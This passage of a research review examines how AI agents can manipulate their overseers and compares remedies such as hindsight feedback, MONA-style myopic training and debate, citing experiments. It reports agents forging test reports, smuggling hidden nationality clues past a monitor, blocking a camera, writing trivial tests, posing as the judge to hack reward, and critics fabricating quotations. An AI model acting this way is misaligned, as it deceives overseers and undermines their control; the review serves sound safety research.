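People rated the two models almost equally at the end of the conversation, so immediate ratings did not reveal that one of them was misleading people. The study shows that hindsight can reveal this when the consequence is a plain fact about a product. It provides less evidence about harder cases. People tested the finished models, but a language model supplied the training feedback. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture processes with many stages.

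Suppose the agent chooses Ada's design and she rates it after using it. She gives X 1 and Y 9 whatever any report said, so the agent delivers Y without sending the honest report, which would lower its score by 1. If Ada chooses what ships, the agent has to persuade her, and a forged report praising Y again scores half a point more than the honest one. Rating in hindsight removes the agent's reason to mislead her into a bad choice, but the agent can still gain by misleading her into a good one. That gain would disappear if she also compared the report with the log before rating the agent and deducted more than half a point for invented figures.

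Hindsight also depends on who does the rating at the end. Alice and the converted Bob would both give high ratings. Seeing the consequences corrects false expectations about facts, but a person whose values have changed judges those consequences by the new values.

### Shortening the agent's horizon

An agent's optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it takes into account. Some researchers recommend short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others point out that an agent can gain from influence in a single step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reconciles these positions by describing three effects of the horizon:

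- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent can't even carry out influence that takes ten steps during training if its horizon is five.
- A longer horizon can make influence worth its initial cost. Bob's conversion, for example, paid off only over three steps or more.
- A longer horizon can reveal the later costs of influence. Clickbait earns a recommender more at once but leaves users disillusioned with its recommendations, which lowers its later rewards. A recommender that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, and one that looks far enough ahead doesn't.

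The same paper makes this effect more precise with a theorem about people who have two possible cognitive states, where the agent's influence moves them permanently from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the influence can exceed the best average available without it, an agent that maximizes the sum of the person's ratings at each moment will have an incentive to influence them once its horizon is long enough. Any one-off loss of reward eventually becomes small next to the accumulated gain. The theorem applies to teaching as much as to manipulation, since it depends only on how highly the person rates things afterwards.

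Shortening the horizon therefore can't separate manipulation from teaching. An agent whose horizon is too short to carry out a long manipulation can't learn to give a long lesson either, and it can still flatter someone in a single reply.

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) found that in simulated five-turn chats, choosing the best reply at each turn could make the whole conversation worse, because replies that were acceptable individually did harm in combination. A system that used feedback on whole conversations to set the balance between helpfulness and caution for each type of user did better. Language models played the users and judged their satisfaction, so the experiment shows how short-sighted training can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does so with people. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for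 people's well-being, similarly claims that ratings collected within one session favour agreement and reassurance over disagreement that would help the user later.

### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

The overseer can supply the foresight that a short-sighted agent lacks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, which shares its first author with the paper on path-specific objectives, propose training an agent on the reward for its present step alone, but including in that reward the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In each state $s_i$ the agent chooses the action that maximises

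$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to give approval without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only one whose steps each look worthwhile to the overseer. In a causal influence diagram, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to control its present approval, for example by making the overseer expect good results.

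Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards.

| Task | What ordinary training taught the agent | What short-sighted training taught it |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns reward for passing them | To write correct but very easy tests, then programs that did badly on independent tests | To write programs that did better on independent tests, though they earned less reward |
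| A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text | To hide clues to nationality in the wording, where a monitor missed them | To decide about as well as possible without using nationality |
| A simulated agent pushes a box into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the task | To block the camera and push in both boxes | To push in one box |

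The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. In the loan task, the experimenters made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision, so an agent had a strong reason to covertly pass it along. To test whether it had, they changed the nationality in each application and left the rest alone. Performance dropped sharply for the ordinary agent but not for the short-sighted one.

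These results concern cheating that takes several steps, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't solve sycophancy, which takes only one. They also expect it to make agents less capable. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that top players at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, but propose it for future ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

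The method makes long lessons possible again, provided the overseer can see what they are meant to achieve. If a tutor starts with an exercise that seems pointless until the fifth session, the overseer may not approve it. She also has to judge the value of information before she has it. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before she decides, but they warn that this makes single-step cheating more likely. So the method rewards honest persuasion only as far as the overseer can tell it from dishonest persuasion.

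Suppose Ada's agent sends its message in one step and delivers a design in the next. If Ada gives no approval points for the message, a short-sighted agent sends nothing, because a message takes effort now and any gain comes later. Suppose she instead gives 3 points to any message that looks like a complete set of test results, because she expects to find it useful. After subtracting effort, the honest report earns the agent 2 points and invented figures earn it 2.5, so it invents them. But it forges only to save effort and has no reason to slant the figures towards X, since it ignores the rating she will give at the next step. If forging took 1.1 points of effort, the agent would send the honest report and then deliver Y. An agent that planned ahead would still forge, because the doctored report with X would earn it 8.9 points and the honest one with Y only 8. If the message and the design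 formed a single step, the method would change nothing.

### Hindsight or foresight

Farquhar and Liang's groups disagree about whether approval should depend on consequences. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model decide on the rewritten application and used its decision as the approval. The agent quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which the frozen copy detected. Farquhar's group concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on what it leads to. They cite hindsight feedback as an alternative but argue that foresight, combined with other methods to deal with single-step cheating, will be safer for very capable systems.

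The experiments' outcome measures differed in quality, so their results don't contradict each other. A television either has an 8K screen or doesn't, and customers cared about exactly that. In the loan task, the recorded outcome rewarded a kind of discrimination that the designers wanted to prevent, so more information about outcomes gave the agent more to exploit. Hindsight is better when the designer trusts the measure of success, and foresight is better when the designer trusts the overseer's understanding of each step. Ada's case favours hindsight, since she can see how a design performs but can't recognise a forged report.

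Later evidence on the short-sighted method is thin. In the original data for the camera task, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training and in none after short-sighted training with perfect approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval with the difference between the predictions of two trained models, one for intended behaviour and one for cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% in the original data. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has barely learned the task has probably had little chance to learn to cheat, so the result can't show that imperfect approval is safe.

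### Influence the overseer accepts beforehand

People have preferences about being influenced as well as about outcomes. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors note that their model of changing people can't state preferences about influence directly, because each rating covers only what happens in the world. They suggest it might help to let a person also rate the change from one cognitive state to another, so that the rating depends on $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ as well as on the state and the action. Bob and Diana, who gave identical ratings in the earlier example, could then differ. Bob might rate becoming a conspiracy theorist very low, while Diana might welcome being talked into exercise.

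In Ada's case, a designer could turn such statements into a rule about which messages may affect her ratings. Suppose she agrees beforehand to see complete test results, whichever design they favour, but refuses selected results and invented figures. The objective then uses the ratings she would have given if only the messages she accepts had affected her. The scores are the same as with the secure log, so the agent sends the honest report and delivers Y.

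But the doctored report also claims to be complete, so the objective needs a log or some other check to classify it. Nobody can list every kind of influence in advance. Ada might agree to receive complete results without thinking to forbid the agent from sending them at midnight, an hour before the decision. If she consents broadly, for example to anything that helps her decide, the agent or the designer has to work out what that includes.

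She will also want to revise the list as she learns, and an agent that gains from a more permissive list has an incentive to talk her into one. Freezing the list removes that incentive but brings back reward lock-in, since she may come to regret what she accepted. Alice, for example, later wanted an exception to her rule against unhealthy food.

### A learning process the overseer can replace

A designer who isn't sure which influence to reward may prefer an objective that people can correct later. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of the designs described earlier. The first, uninfluenceable learning, lets an agent prepare for what it may learn about people's wishes. The second has the agent plan as though today's reward function will stay in force, so it accepts corrections. The combined agent uses uninfluenceable learning but plans as though its current learning process will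 stay in place. Replacing that process would not affect anything the agent is trying to achieve, so it has no reason to prevent the replacement. If the learning goes wrong, the overseer can substitute a process that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into the second design.

This proposal changes who makes the final decision, but not which kinds of influence benefit the agent. It would let designers try a permissive objective, such as one that rewards persuasion, and withdraw it if the agent starts to manipulate people. But the overseer has to notice the problem, and the proposal gives the agent no reason to tell her about it.

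This design also doesn't protect Ada when she is the one who is wrong. Her direct learner delivers Y over her objection. If she replaces its learning process with one that takes her ratings at face value, it delivers X. An agent that resisted the replacement would have served her better this time, though she had no way of knowing that. She needs the agent to explain why her ratings are out of date and then let her decide. But the agent gains nothing by explaining, because the indifference that stops it from resisting a replacement also removes its reason to argue honestly against one.

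Everitt and colleagues argue for the proposal from causal diagrams and report no training experiment.

### The six proposals compared

The last column separates proposals with experimental support from trained models from those whose case here rests on argument.

| Proposal | Influence it lets through | Main weakness | What happens to Ada | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for understanding | Teaching on matters the designer can mark | The agent may neglect everything else | Honest report, then Y if her new ratings count | Argument and example |
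| Separate rater | Influence on the person taught, with credit if the rater gives it | The person taught may influence the rater | Honest report and Y if Ben has the results and rewards accuracy | Argument and example |
| Hindsight feedback | Influence whose consequences the person approves of | Well-meant lies, changed values and consequences that come too late | Y, but with no report or an invented one | Trained language models and a study with 200 people |
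| Short horizon with approval | Steps the overseer expects to be useful | Deception within one step | A report, which the agent invents if that is cheaper | Trained language models and simulated grid worlds |
| Influence accepted beforehand | Whatever the person agreed to | Someone has to classify each message, and the list can become outdated | Honest report and Y, given a log | Argument and example |
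| Replaceable learning process | Depends on the process in use | The agent has no reason to warn the overseer | Y, unless she overrules it | Argument from causal diagrams |

Designers could combine several of these objectives. Hindsight feedback would penalise a slanted report that led Ada to a bad design, and a quiz marked against the log would penalise a well-meant lie. Hindsight feedback is harder to combine with far-sighted approval, because it relies on consequences that far-sighted approval has to exclude.

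In every case where Ada reliably gets an honest report, someone has a source of facts that the agent can't alter, such as the log or Ben's copy of the results. For many questions, no such source exists when the overseer must decide. A designer could still have a second AI argue against the first, as in the method called debate, but both AIs would then have a reason to persuade the overseer.

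## Whether rewarding persuasion leaves overseers better informed

Debate rewards persuasion. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge picks one, and the system that argued for it earns the reward. Designers let both systems influence the judge because they expect each to expose the other's falsehoods.

### How debate is meant to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. In a common version, the designers give two AI systems, called debaters, different answers to defend. Both write their first arguments at the same time, so neither has the advantage of replying. Each then reads the other's argument and responds, for a fixed number of rounds. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer, so one debater wins and the other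 loses.

The method rests on the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In Ada's case, suppose one agent proposes a design and a second agent, the critic, argues against it. The proposer earns 10 points if Ada accepts the design, and the critic earns 10 if she refuses. An honest report still lowers the sender's score by 1 and a doctored one by 0.5. When one side sends a doctored report, the other exposes it with probability $q$. Ada decides against the forger if the forgery is exposed and believes it otherwise. If the proposer submits Y with the honest report and the critic forges a case against it, the proposer earns $10q - 1$ on average. If it submits X with a doctored report, it earns $10(1-q) - 0.5$ on average. Honesty therefore earns the proposer more once $q$ exceeds 52.5%.

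That threshold applies to an agent that can choose which design to defend. If the designers assign it to defend X, no honest report will help it, and it gains by forging as long as $q$ is below 95%. Such a debate can still lead Ada to the right design, but only because she recognizes that one of the debaters is misleading her.

$q$ depends on Ada as well as on the agents, because she has to recognise a sound refutation. If the opposing agent can open a log that neither agent can alter, $q$ is close to 1. If she has only two contradictory reports, $q$ may be no higher than 1/2.

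*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) compares proposals for safe AI using causal influence diagrams. In a diagram of debate, a path runs from each debater's argument through the judge's beliefs to the verdict and the debater's reward, so both debaters can have an instrumental control incentive on those beliefs. Adding an opponent creates a second path to the judge's beliefs but doesn't remove the first. If the debaters' rewards are not strictly opposed, they might do better by misleading the judge together. The diagram doesn't show whether the judge ends up right, so finding that out requires experiments.

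### Evidence the judge cannot see

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave language models science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and asked questions about them. The judges saw each question and two possible answers, but not the story. In a debate, two copies of a model defended one answer each over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison method, a single model defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. Debaters and consultants could quote the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. The table gives the share of questions the judges answered correctly.

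| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive. They had a model write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model, which had not seen the story either, rated most likely to win, so the selection didn't require knowing the right answer. As debaters became more persuasive, their advantage when defending the right answer grew, and the AI judges became more accurate. As consultants became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate, because the optimisation helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for the truth and so had more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods.

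So the same pressure to persuade had opposite effects depending on whether the persuader had an opponent. But the opponents had a tool for quoting the original story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell. The tool plays the role of Ada's log. The models had also been trained in ways that incline them towards honesty, so the result may not hold for deceptive ones.

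Khan's group selected persuasive arguments without training the models on them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were right 4 percentage points more often after models were trained to win debates. Training consultants to convince a judge brought no such gain.

### A judge who can check the work

Many overseers can see the work but may not be able to tell whether it is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this situation with programming problems and abstract puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared debate with a consultant arguing alone, and let the consultant defend its own solution because debate would too easily beat one forced to argue for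 something it would reject.

The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models and made no difference in the other two. In those three, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 points. This matters for training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

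Elasky and colleagues found that the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked less and summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the effect came from one independent critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the limit as a minimum level of judge capability.

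This result is awkward for overseers because they need help most when they are least able to check it. A judge who treats the critic as another witness is influenced by two sources and has no way to choose between them.

### What models learn when they train against a judge

An oversight method has to keep working while the agent learns how to exploit it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged the solutions. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgments in which the judge marked its answer correct. The experimenters knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

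Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge began to repeat the solver's steps, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 minus the solver's. The judge remained about as reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, only slightly higher than the 72.6% reached without a critic. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

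The critic's behaviour is less encouraging. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for winning, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, and others quibbled over the wording of the problem. In early trials, the critic's messages grew longer until it won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

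When the experimenters weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for some of the judge's weakness, although the solver wrote in capital letters and made accusations as well as discussing the mathematics.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, which they attribute to the truth being the easier way to win. In another test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which they took from the answer key. The same critic learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task, but it was slow to learn the separate, harder skill of convincing a weak judge.

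Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and co-authors in which debate training also improved the solver's accuracy, while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems and deliberately limited the model's reasoning. Both experiments used mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Kenton's group expects judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that only sound plausible in subjects without such clear answers.

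### People who start out with the wrong belief

Overseers usually have opinions before anyone argues with them, as Ada did. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people so that about half held a false general belief about a scientific or technological topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read arguments from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Participants made 507 decisions in total across five set-ups.

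People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of the model, but it did not really change after a conversation with one consultant (51.3% to 48.8%). Both groups had to rely on arguments, without a tool that verified quotations, which may be one reason the debate group finished far below the 88% in Khan's experiment. The tasks also differ too much for a direct comparison.

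After the debate, some participants answered a related question instead of the one the debaters had argued about. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether debate teaches people something they can use elsewhere. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing in a sample this size. Combining the votes of several people who had read the debates brought accuracy to between 62% and 65%. Letting them discuss the question first did not improve accuracy further.

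AI judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief, debate made it more accurate if the belief was true and less accurate if it was false, because it used the debate to find support for that belief.

Carro and colleagues also question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 16.5% of the time, while those in the minority with the wrong answer did so 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. This is indirect evidence about debate, because the judges were discussing a finished debate and none was rewarded for exposing another's error. But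 it suggests that similar judges can persuade each other to abandon a right answer.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Ordinary feedback training resembles consultancy because one system tries to satisfy one judge. After such training, the models that Wen and colleagues tested won more approval but did not become more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) interprets this change as a jump to a different style of answering that suits the flawed reward, so more of the same feedback would not gradually correct it.

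*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar effect in a marketplace test. After feedback training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the original model. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements. The three selected test results in Ada's case are an example of paltering, which a critic with access to the other seven could expose.

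An opponent may do little for the few gullible users whom the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out. It would have to be present in those conversations, and the user would have to listen to it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the withdrawn GPT-4o update validated a user's claim to be God. A user who welcomes that answer has little reason to side with an opponent who disputes it.

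A lone adviser has an advantage over a debate when it is right, because nobody argues against it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two methods on claims about Covid-19 and the climate. AI judges gained more from an adviser who defended the truth than from a debate, but lost more when the adviser was wrong. A designer who already knew the adviser was reliable would not need an opponent, but the purpose of oversight is to establish whether it is reliable.

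### How closely persuasion follows the truth

AI systems now persuade better in text than skilled people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

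AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers. Competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition still trailed the AI systems by 4.1 points after preparing for the topics and then practising against the AI that had beaten them. In a separate test, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI than after talking to a fundraiser.

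The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations among 13 groups, so they don't prove that making more claims makes a persuader more persuasive.

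Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. That feeling is therefore a poor measure of teaching, and a designer who rewarded it would reward falsehoods as much as facts.

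An earlier study from the same line of research, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions tended to produce many inaccurate claims. But telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The inaccuracies may therefore be a by-product of making many claims quickly. If so, rewarding an agent for persuasion would give it no particular reason either to lie or to avoid lying.

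Policy opinions have no correct answers, so these experiments can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested persuasion on questions that do. When people were unsure, AI models persuaded them equally well of true and false answers. Arguing for a falsehood worked less well on people who were already confident of the truth. But only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of answers were both confident and correct. Arguing for the truth also gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones, which may mean that the advantage shrinks as systems become more persuasive.

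When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But if an overseer's rating goes straight into training, it has already influenced the model by then.

### Compared with an agent that gains nothing by persuading

None of these experiments trained an agent on an objective that removes the incentive to influence its overseer and then measured what the overseer knew, though some of their comparison conditions come close.

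An agent rewarded only for being correct gains nothing from the judge's opinion. In Kenton's maths experiment, rewarding correctness was the best training method, ahead of debate. Wen and colleagues also rewarded their models for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The work became more correct, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering model had no reason to explain itself well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and the judges often said they were unsure. Ada's direct learner likewise delivered the right design but left her thinking it was the wrong one. Where an answer key exists, blocking influence improves the work but may not leave the overseer any better informed.

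Without an answer key, a design that blocks influence often has to rely on what the overseer believed beforehand. In Carro's debates, people's initial answers were right 41.3% of the time, so with two options, rewarding agreement with them would have favoured the wrong answer more often than the right one. After the debate, people's answers were right slightly more often than wrong. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers sought out people with false beliefs, and relying on initial beliefs would do less harm with a better-informed group. Allowing the agent's influence without adding an opponent would not have helped, since people were no more accurate after hearing from the consultant.

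Khan's experiment is more favourable to a lone persuader. People who questioned a single consultant were right more often than people with no help, even though half the consultants were defending a wrong answer. Unlike Carro's participants, they had verified quotations to rely on. Freezing their judgments beforehand would have prevented that gain. But Khan's AI judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive, and training pushes an agent to be more persuasive.

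The same difference in evidence may affect how far overseers can trust their own certainty. In Khan's debates, people who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. In Carro's, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Both groups of researchers suggest training only on confident verdicts, but in Carro's debates a quarter of those verdicts would still reward the wrong answer.
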